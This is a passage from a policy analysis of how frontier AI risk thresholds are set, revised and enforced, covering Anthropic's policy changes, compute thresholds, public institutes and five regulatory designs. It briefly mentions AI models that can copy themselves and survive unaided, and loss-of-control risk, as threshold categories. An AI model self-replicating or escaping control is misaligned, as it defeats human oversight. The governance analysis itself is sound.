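| Panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies, for example with governments setting outer limits and companies setting individual thresholds | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Of all the statements in the survey, the experts most firmly rejected the one that companies alone should set thresholds. But they were neutral about one way of dividing the decision, in which governments set the outer limits and companies set the details. They may have objected to the role of companies more than to the division. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds (1.54), and they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to companies (0.79) for checking whether a model has exceeded a threshold.

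Their favourite option, a panel, leaves open the hardest question, which is who decides when its members disagree. The experts also favoured input on thresholds from academics (1.43) over input from the people most affected by the risks (1.04), and rated input from the public lowest (0.66). Some argued that the public lacks technical knowledge. That is a good reason to keep the public out of test design, but it doesn't justify ignoring its views on how much risk to accept.

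The experts mildly supported basing risk limits on expert opinion (0.63), limits in other industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about Starr's idea of inferring limits from the risks people accept in daily life (−0.02).

Private-sector respondents supported outside control less than other respondents did. They rated the statement that companies should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold at 0.5, compared with 1.33 from everyone else. They were also neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which the others favoured. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so these differences are imprecise.

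The results show what a well-informed group thought in 2024, but they are not a substitute for public consent. More than two-thirds of those invited belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts, and almost half of those who gave a location lived in the US or the UK. Fewer than 130 answered the question about who should set thresholds. That question also didn't distinguish between types of threshold, so respondents could not say that a legislature should set the tolerable risk and a laboratory the test cut-off. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have suggested to respondents that they are.

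A public online consultation drew only 45 participants, all volunteers. No one in either exercise was asked what probability of a disaster they would accept.

### Who can do the technical part?

Developers know most about their own models, can test them before anyone else and can pay the highest salaries. A public institute, by contrast, can run the same test on every company's models and use secret intelligence about how many people are trying to build weapons. Independent evaluators such as METR have shown they can find weaknesses in a company's reasoning, but the company decides what they may see and, as Anthropic's redactions showed, what they may publish.

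The most obvious candidates are three public bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of the figures below are older than others, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Body | Staff and money | Access to models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | Voluntary | None |
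| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Voluntary agreements | None of its own, though the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, only some of them working on the safety of general-purpose models | Can demand it | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The British institute has the strongest technical record of the three but the least power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting skilled people despite paying less than companies. But it cannot compel a company to share a model, and both writers think its access has been under threat. The Commons committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company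 disagree about whether a model is safe. It includes the lack of legal powers to obtain models and halt their deployment among the ten gaps it identifies.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If the institute had such powers, companies might share less with it, since they may be more open with a research partner than with an inspector who can punish them. Parliament could reduce this problem by writing the right to obtain models into law, giving enforcement to another body, and leaving the institute to test and advise.

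The EU has the opposite problem. Its AI Office has strong legal powers, but it has to judge thresholds written by much larger and better-paid teams at the companies. In 2025 it offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with assessing risks and testing models. Contractors can fill gaps in expertise, but the office still needs enough specialists of its own to tell whether the contractors are right.

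The American centre seems the least well funded. The Commerce Department has the power to act on the centre's findings, but outsiders cannot tell how much the department's June decision against Anthropic's models relied on the centre's tests.

More public money would help all three, though it would not end their dependence on the industry. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) earmarks the institute's extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The same package includes a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory will not regulate either company, but its scientists are among the people a British government would naturally consult about a threshold for biological weapons, and they will do their research with tools the two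 companies donated.

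## How can a threshold be revised without being loosened on demand?

Some of the knowledge behind a threshold will soon be out of date, whoever sets it. A threshold that nobody updates can stop covering the models it was meant for, but a company that can easily update the threshold that binds it may loosen it just as a model reaches it. California's compute threshold is already becoming outdated, and Anthropic has loosened several of its own requirements shortly before they would have applied.

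### Leading models below the legal line

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

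California's SB 53 also sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and counts the same stages of training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model is not a frontier model under the law, even if it is the most capable in the world.

Most of the law's duties depend on that definition. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, and only those models need a public report by the time they are released. Under SB 53, Anthropic could therefore have released most of its 2026 models without covering them in its safety framework or publishing reports on them, though it publishes safety reports anyway. New York and Illinois use the same figure.

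Anthropic still falls under the law if it has trained at least one model above the line. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could well be above it. But the law would not cover a company with equally good algorithms that never trained a model above the line, however high its revenue.

The figure has aged mainly because developers now get more from each operation. Anthropic estimated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that better algorithms were worth a 2.8-fold increase in compute every year. If that rate has held since October 2023, when President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure, a model that needed 10^26 operations then would need about 4 × 10^24 now, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The estimate leaves out improvements made after pretraining, which Anthropic informally put at another threefold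 a year.

Whether legislators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. They would have to lower it each year to catch every model with a fixed dangerous ability, and it would soon cover many ordinary models. If they want to single out the leading developers, they would have to track the compute those developers use, which can rise or fall. California's stated reason for its threshold concerns the most advanced models, but the catastrophes it wants to prevent would be just as harmful after more advanced models appear.

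backslashN worries about international agreements too. Some proposals rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and they would fail if developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic revised its policy eight times. The early versions included a promise to pause. Under version 2.2, if a model needed the stronger safeguards called ASL-3 before they were ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those were not good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until that model's security met the standard.

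The table draws mainly on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Added or tightened | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for speeding up AI research | A sixfold safety margin; full testing every three months (now six); automatic safeguards for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
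| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | The promise to pause; the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job; a firm requirement for security against states |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews | Access to the full risk report for all regularly cleared staff (now at least 200 people) |

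Some of these changes corrected what Anthropic had come to see as mistakes. By 2024, for example, it believed that the level of self-copying ability specified in its first policy did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. On May 14, 2025, that version removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard had to protect against, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. This may be right, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had found the requirement unnecessary or had been unable to meet it in time.

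Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the promise to pause. The company argued that if it paused alone, less careful rivals could set the pace. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a further reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

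Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later warmed to it. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas Anthropic will draw less attention if it admits a high risk in a report and justifies the release. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

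Some critics complained that Anthropic had made the promise look more binding than it was, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. They also fear that developers who modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken them without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports.

The rewrite made a practical difference within nine months. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In version 2.2, meeting the nearest equivalent required security that could stop a state from stealing the model. Since version 3.0, such security has been only a recommendation for the whole industry, so Anthropic could meet the threshold and continue without it. The definitions differ, so the same progress might not have met the 2025 threshold. The case also lends some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives,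 because the company declared that it had met the threshold after making the consequences milder, though nobody can know whether it would have been as open under the old rules.

Anthropic then held back some models anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it had also delayed training. These steps count in the company's favour. But under version 3.4 Anthropic must delay only in a few defined situations, and it can end a voluntary pause without breaking a promise.

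### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Anthropic's promise to pause had always allowed an exception. Under the first policy, Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception considerably. It let the company lower its requirements if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The change log for version 2.0 describes the most notable changes but omits this one.

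Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements that it could lower if rivals fell short, and it now begins with looser ones that it will raise in certain situations:

- If it has a clear lead with a model past the research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
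- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

This list omits the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. The stricter duties also apply only when Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell. When Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, the requirements are now low, whereas they used to stay high.

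OpenAI's clause works more like Anthropic's old one, except that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival whose weaker safeguards it cites. The case for such clauses is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if attackers can use another.

If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 80%, OpenAI could go down to 85% and still be more protective. If the rival later improved to 95%, OpenAI's model would become the easier one to misuse. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival stops two companies from taking turns lowering their safeguards below each other's, but both could settle just above the least careful developer. A clause like this needs a date or event that triggers a return to the original safeguards, and neither company's clause had one.

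### How long a revision takes

| What changes | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes it with a change log | Four revisions in the 134 days after version 3.0 |
| The EU's compute threshold | The European Commission consults national experts and adopts a delegated act, which the European Parliament or national governments can block | Three to six months after adoption, plus drafting |
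| California's definitions | The Department of Technology makes recommendations every year, the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it | Usually about a year after the recommendation |
| An ISO standard | A committee votes on whether to revise it, experts write a draft, and national standards bodies vote on the result | A review at least every five years, then often two or three years for the revision |

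Anthropic's procedure is the fastest, and no outsider can block a change. In version 2.2 of its policy, the company promised to publish a new policy before any changes took effect, but since version 3.0 it has promised only to publish "prior to or on" the effective date. SB 53 is laxer, allowing publication up to 30 days after the change.

The AI Act tells the Commission to update the compute threshold when necessary to reflect progress in algorithms and hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a rule by which the Commission can change specified details of an EU law. The Commission could raise or lower the number this way. The Parliament and governments have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The process is reasonably quick and leaves elected bodies a veto, but it applies only to the figure that helps determine which models the rules cover. No public body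 has a similar power over capability thresholds.

California's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. A bill based on them would normally pass by that September and take effect at the start of 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators voted for it to take effect immediately. At Anthropic's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by 64% during 2027.

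Standards bodies are slower still. ISO published editions of its risk standard for medical devices in 2000, 2007 and 2019. Setting a review date doesn't guarantee that the review happens on time. The EPA has missed many of its five-year deadlines for reviewing air quality limits.

### Making loosening slower than tightening

A developer or regulator that learns of a new danger should be able to tighten a threshold the same day. Loosening one is rarely as urgent, so the law could require advance notice. Under a 60-day rule, Anthropic would have had to announce its change on insiders by mid-March 2025. But people outside the company would not have known that a model was about to come under the standard. Notice is most useful if the developer must also disclose which models in training may soon reach the threshold.

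Published reasons help less when the developer chooses what to explain. Williams and Freund found no explanation in version 3.0 for why Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the framework, along with its plan to keep assessing cyberattack abilities. Anthropic keeps a better record of its safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which shows the original wording and target date of each former goal beside the outcome. For example, Anthropic aimed by January 2027 to be at least as good as outside bounty hunters at finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards, and it completed that goal in October 2026. Recording thresholds in the same way would make an unannounced loosening easy to spot.

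American law on household appliances goes further and forbids loosening efficiency standards. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration tried to replace this with 20%, but in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004) a federal appeals court ruled that the Energy Department could not weaken a standard it had already published. Under the Clean Water Act's milder rule, regulators generally cannot relax a pollution limit when they renew a factory's permit, but there are exceptions, including for technical mistakes and some kinds of new information.

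The most useful restriction might be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the developer announces it. The developer could then correct a bad threshold for future models, but could not exempt a finished model that had just reached the old one.

Expiry dates suit exceptions better than thresholds. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because of a rival's dangerous model, the change could lapse after 90 days unless OpenAI showed that the model was still as dangerous. If the threshold itself expired, a developer would gain by delaying the new one.

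Legislators could also approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does for AI-enabled medical devices. A law could lower the compute threshold by a factor of 2.8 each year, from 10^26 to about 3.6 × 10^25 after one year and 1.3 × 10^25 after two. Legislators would not have to pass a new bill each year, but any error in the rate would make the threshold less accurate every year. A fixed schedule would not work for biological uplift, which has no steady trend to follow.

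All these rules depend on someone deciding whether a change loosens a threshold, which can be difficult. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The new wording is stricter about damage, because it covers damage comparable to that of COVID-19 rather than only damage "far beyond" it. But it is looser about the model's role, because the model must now be able to replace a scarce expert, where before it only had to help significantly. An assessor could apply both versions to the same set of models and treat the change as a loosening if any model that needed safeguards under the old version didn't need them under the new one.

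#### Would early mistakes become permanent?

A rule that makes loosening difficult can lock in a bad guess. Such a rule might have held Anthropic to its original threshold for self-copying, and could have kept the US nitrogen oxide limit for cars at 0.4 grams per mile after the EPA began to doubt its measurements. Developers who knew they could not easily relax a threshold would also have a reason to start with a weak or vague one. That would undermine Karnofsky's approach of publishing rough commitments early and improving them.

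These arguments are good against an absolute ban like the one for appliances, but much weaker against a delay with exceptions for proven errors. If a threshold is too strict, the developer loses sales and the public loses some benefits during the two or three months before it can be relaxed, whereas relaxing a correct threshold too soon could allow an attack that nobody can undo. To keep developers from starting with weak thresholds, legislators could exempt new thresholds from the delay for their first year, provided that no model had yet come close to them.

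It is harder to stop a developer from interpreting a threshold generously than from changing it. A company that cannot change the threshold can still decide that its model has not reached it, and the temptation to do so grows with how much the company stands to lose if it has. A slow process for loosening thresholds therefore offers much less protection if the developer also judges the test results.

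## Which ways of sharing the decision have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Someone has to propose the threshold, approve it, test models against it, and stop the release if a model fails. Most proposals give at least some of this work to someone other than the developer, because a developer that judges its own test results can weaken any threshold. Five basic designs assign these roles differently.

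| Design | Who proposes the number | Who approves it | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What companies keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard scale | Government agencies | The same agencies | Federal examiners | Nobody, in the published outline | The decision to release |
| Risk limit in law | An agency, working from a limit set by the legislature | The agency, after public comment | The agency or its contractors | The agency | The choice of safeguards |
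| Safety case | The developer | A regulator | Mostly the developer | The regulator | The first draft of the threshold, and most of the evidence |
| Technical standard | A committee, mostly from industry | The committee, then a legislature or agency | The developer or a certifier | Whoever enforces the law | Many of the votes, and any values the standard leaves open |
| Licensed verifiers | Private verifiers, working to outcomes set by government | The government, by licensing the verifier | The verifier | The government | Usually the choice of verifier |

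To compare the proposals, consider an invented case in which a developer wants to release a model in two months. A small trial suggests that without safeguards the model would triple a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, but the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.

### A common hazard scale

In November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed that government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels and specify the safeguards each level requires. It is a policy outline, not a bill, and names no author or sponsor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would define the levels with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards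 matched its level.

The outline is based on two existing scales. The Energy Department classifies nuclear buildings mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. For years, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 was enough to make a building a nuclear facility, until officials used newer estimates of radiation doses to raise the figure to 38.6 grams. Biosafety levels depend more on judgement, because experts consider how easily a microbe spreads, how deadly it is and whether a treatment exists. An AI scale would be closer to biosafety levels, because a model's ability to help an attacker can't be measured as directly as a mass of plutonium.

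The agencies might require strong safeguards once a model doubles a novice's chances. The best estimate for the example model, 3, is above that threshold, but the low estimate, 1.5, is below it, so the scale would also need a rule for uncertain results.

The outline gives the agencies six months to publish the levels, which looks optimistic. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the US passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. But once the levels existed, examiners already working inside the company could probably classify a new model in weeks.

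But the outline gives nobody the power to block a release, so the developer could dispute the examiners' finding and release the model on schedule. The SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill from two Democrats and a Republican, would create that power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that government evaluators inside the companies would test models against government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which is almost four generations of models if a new one arrives every 20 weeks.

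Agencies can also come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If these officials assigned hazard levels, a president could press them to put a favoured company's model one level lower.

### A risk limit set in law

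A legislature could instead decide how much risk people should have to bear and leave an agency to work out which AI capabilities would create more risk than that. Nuclear power is the closest precedent, although nuclear regulators usually choose the acceptable risk as well. Behrens and Özcan compared four industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. They found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must then show that their products are safe enough. Countries with decades of experience running reactors can still set different limits. France's limit on the chance of serious damage to a reactor core, 1 in 100,000 a year, is ten times stricter than the American one.

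Suppose legislators tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from the example model. With the same invented attack figures as before, the permitted multiple is 6 if there are 20 attempts a year and 1.5 if there are 200. The model's estimated multiple of 3 is below the first limit but above the second. A twofold safety margin would halve the higher limit to 3, which the model reaches. The model would then need stronger safeguards under either estimate of attempts, so the agency could act without first settling how many attackers there are.

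Setting such a limit could take years. The US nuclear regulator published draft safety goals in 1982 and the final version in 1986. An AI agency could issue a provisional threshold sooner, but it would probably rely on secret intelligence to estimate the number of attempted attacks. Officials who wanted to help the industry could lower that estimate without the public knowing, unless someone with a security clearance, such as a member of a legislature's intelligence committee, checked it.

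A legislature could also ban a type of AI outright. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Officials would still need a threshold, because they would have to decide which test results show that a system is superintelligent.

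### A safety case that a regulator can reject

Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed numbers. As Behrens and Özcan explain, a plant's operator submits a safety case that covers all potential hazards, and the regulator judges each plant individually. Under this approach, an AI developer would propose a threshold for its model and could not release the model until the regulator accepted its safety case.

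Two American proposals would also require companies to get permission before training or releasing certain models. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and that private organisations would do the testing. The campaign group ControlAI wants developers to get a licence before any training run above 10^25 operations. Applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk and for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous.

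The developer of the example model might propose a limit of 5 and argue that the model, at 3, is safely below it. The regulator could reply that the true multiple may be 6, and refuse approval until the developer ran a larger trial or strengthened its safeguards. The main advantage of this design is that the developer has to wait when the evidence is weak, instead of the public being exposed to the risk. But the regulator might accept a limit of 5 from one company and insist on 3 from another, and would then have to explain why.

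Careful review can be slow. Britain's assessments of two recent reactor designs, the EPR and the ABWR, took four to five years each. An AI regulator that had to decide on the example model within two months would probably need to start while the model was still in training.

The people who write a safety case also usually expect to conclude that their product is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer's safety case could likewise omit a way to build a weapon with the model's help, and a regulator that mainly checked the developer's reasoning might not notice.

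### A technical standard with legal force

Legislators can also give legal effect to a number that a standards body has chosen. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a developer complies with a requirement if it follows an official European standard covering that requirement.

An international body can set a limit without settling its members' disagreement about how much risk to accept, as happened in food safety. Two UN agencies run the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards that national regulators use as a reference. World Trade Organization rules give the standards more force by presuming that a country's food limits are lawful if they follow them. In 2012, Codex members voted 69 to 67 to allow small residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The EU, which had opposed this, kept its ban.

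For the example model, a committee would have to agree on how to run an uplift trial and what result is too high. It might agree on the method but set no limit, as the IEEE group did for automated driving. Standards bodies also normally circulate drafts widely, but a precise account of what help makes a biological weapon feasible could itself help an attacker. A new standard would probably take two or three years, by which time the developer would have replaced the model several times.

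### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would decide which outcomes it wants and license private organisations that seem able to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these organisations and follow its rules. The organisations would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

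In the example, the government might require that AI add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a biological attack. One verifier might translate this into a limit of 2 and another into a limit of 4, giving the developer a reason to hire the second. Setting up the licensing system might take a year or more, but a verifier could then assess the model within weeks.

The design depends on the government being able to tell whether a verifier is doing a good job. Suppose the models approved by a careful verifier add a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of an attack, and those approved by a lax one add a 1 in 1,000 risk. The chance of five years without an attack is 99.95% in the first case and 99.5% in the second. The government would almost certainly see no attacks in either case, so it could not tell which licence to withdraw. A lax verifier would be easier to spot for common cyberattacks.

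The market for verifiers would also be tiny. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so a verifier that offended one could lose a fifth of its possible customers. Khan suggests that with so few developers to assess, the government could do the work itself faster and more independently.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers. The government could block dangerous models, but according to Hashim and colleagues, the bill contains no binding federal safety standards. The verifiers would therefore have no common limit to apply. Separately, the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

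### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses aviation regulation as the model for the June proposal, which would make testing compulsory and create a power to block releases. A public agency or licensed private organisations could run the tests, so the proposal is closest to the verifier design.

Anthropic's detailed version (2026) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up whose revenue is below California's threshold. Anthropic also suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones to developers at random, so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

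But the comparison with aviation does not extend to choosing the number. The US aviation regulator specifies how rare a catastrophic failure must be, whereas Anthropic would have each developer write its own safety framework. An independent evaluator would then judge whether a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" remained, but Anthropic does not say how large a risk must be to count as significant. One optional safeguard against arbitrary decisions would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could intervene only if the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk, or if the required reports and evaluations were missing or inadequate.

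Aviation also shows that a company can undermine a strict public limit by deciding which cases it applies to. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within seconds if a flight-control system on the 737 MAX activated by mistake, so it did not classify this failure as catastrophic. The strictest requirements therefore did not apply, and the failure later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

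Anthropic's next proposal gave the government less power. In October 2026 the company circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The example model might pass even if everyone agreed it was dangerous, because a novice would still need months to make a weapon and the risk might not look imminent on the day of release.

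Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

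OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states that governments must ultimately determine the rules, but it leaves developers with more control than Anthropic's June proposal does. The federal testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and the developer would only have to publish the findings and its response. In the example, the developer could release the model the day after the centre concluded that it gives novices dangerous help. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits would be the main deterrents.

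If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without an evaluation. For example, if the centre can complete four evaluations within a 60-day deadline and five developers submit models at once, one model can be released untested. Khan therefore argues that the requirement is only as strong as the centre's capacity. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode those laws before the centre had working tests, neither system would protect the public in the meantime.

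OpenAI's later paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, is mostly about cyber defence. In it, OpenAI promises separate proposals on the pace of development that would combine agreements among developers with government incentives.

### Developers beyond the law's reach

None of these designs would bind a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. A country can set conditions for companies that sell there, but an attacker can download the weights without buying from any of them. Suppose American safeguards stop the example model from helping novices at all, while a foreign open-weight model doubles their chances. The national threshold would then reduce the multiple from 3 to 2, whereas without the foreign model it would fall to 1.

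If open-weight models take six months to match the example model, the country may also have gained that time to prepare. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its June proposals, recommends screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for unusual outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment, all of which help wherever the dangerous model comes from.

An international agreement could set a common way to test models, so that governments could rely on each other's results. OpenAI suggests that the existing network of government AI safety institutes could develop shared methods and eventually help governments check whether others were keeping their promises.

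Governments could agree on tests without agreeing on how much risk to tolerate. Many of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards are not legally binding and leave the exact thresholds to national regulators, according to Behrens and Özcan. That flexibility is more dangerous for AI, because people everywhere could download models from the most permissive country. An agreement would therefore need at least a common minimum standard for publishing model weights.

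An international agreement would also need inspections and a reason for countries to join. Nuclear inspectors can measure and seal physical material, but a developer can copy a model's weights onto a few drives, so AI inspectors would probably have to watch large training clusters or work inside the companies. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Countries that make advanced AI chips could similarly refuse to sell them to countries that reject inspections, though this would have less effect on a country able to make its own. Barrett reports that technology executives urged the United Nations to act in September 2026, but governments have not yet made such an agreement.

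### Scoring the designs

These ratings are for a biological threshold, on the assumption that a public body can stop a release. The evidence would be better for cyberattacks under every design, because they happen often enough to be counted.

| Design | Resistance to capture | Technical expertise | Ease of sound revision | Evidence behind the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard scale | Fair: one public scale makes favours easier to see, but politicians can press the agencies | Good: it combines weapons specialists, intelligence officers and AI testers | Fair: agencies can act without a new law, but the outline has no procedure for revisions | Fair: agencies would test the levels against real incidents, but have no AI-assisted biological attacks to study |
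| Risk limit in law | Good: legislators vote openly on the tolerated risk, though officials can still adjust secret estimates | Fair: the agency needs scarce specialists | Good: the agency can update the threshold without changing the tolerated risk | Fair: the calculation shows which assumptions matter, but the number of attacks is a guess |
| Safety case | Fair: the regulator can refuse, but the developer frames the argument | Good: it uses the developer's knowledge of its own model, if the regulator can check it | Fair: each new model brings a fresh review, which can also loosen the limit | Good: the developer has to fill gaps in the evidence before release |
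| Technical standard | Poor: people from the industry hold many of the votes | Fair: members know the technology but may not see intelligence about attackers | Poor: a revision often takes two or three years | Fair: several companies can pool their data, but the committee may leave the number blank |
| Licensed verifiers | Poor if developers choose and pay them, fair if the government assigns them | Good: they can specialise and pay more than the government | Fair: they can change a test in weeks, but competition rewards looser limits | Poor: attacks are too rare to show which verifier is lax |
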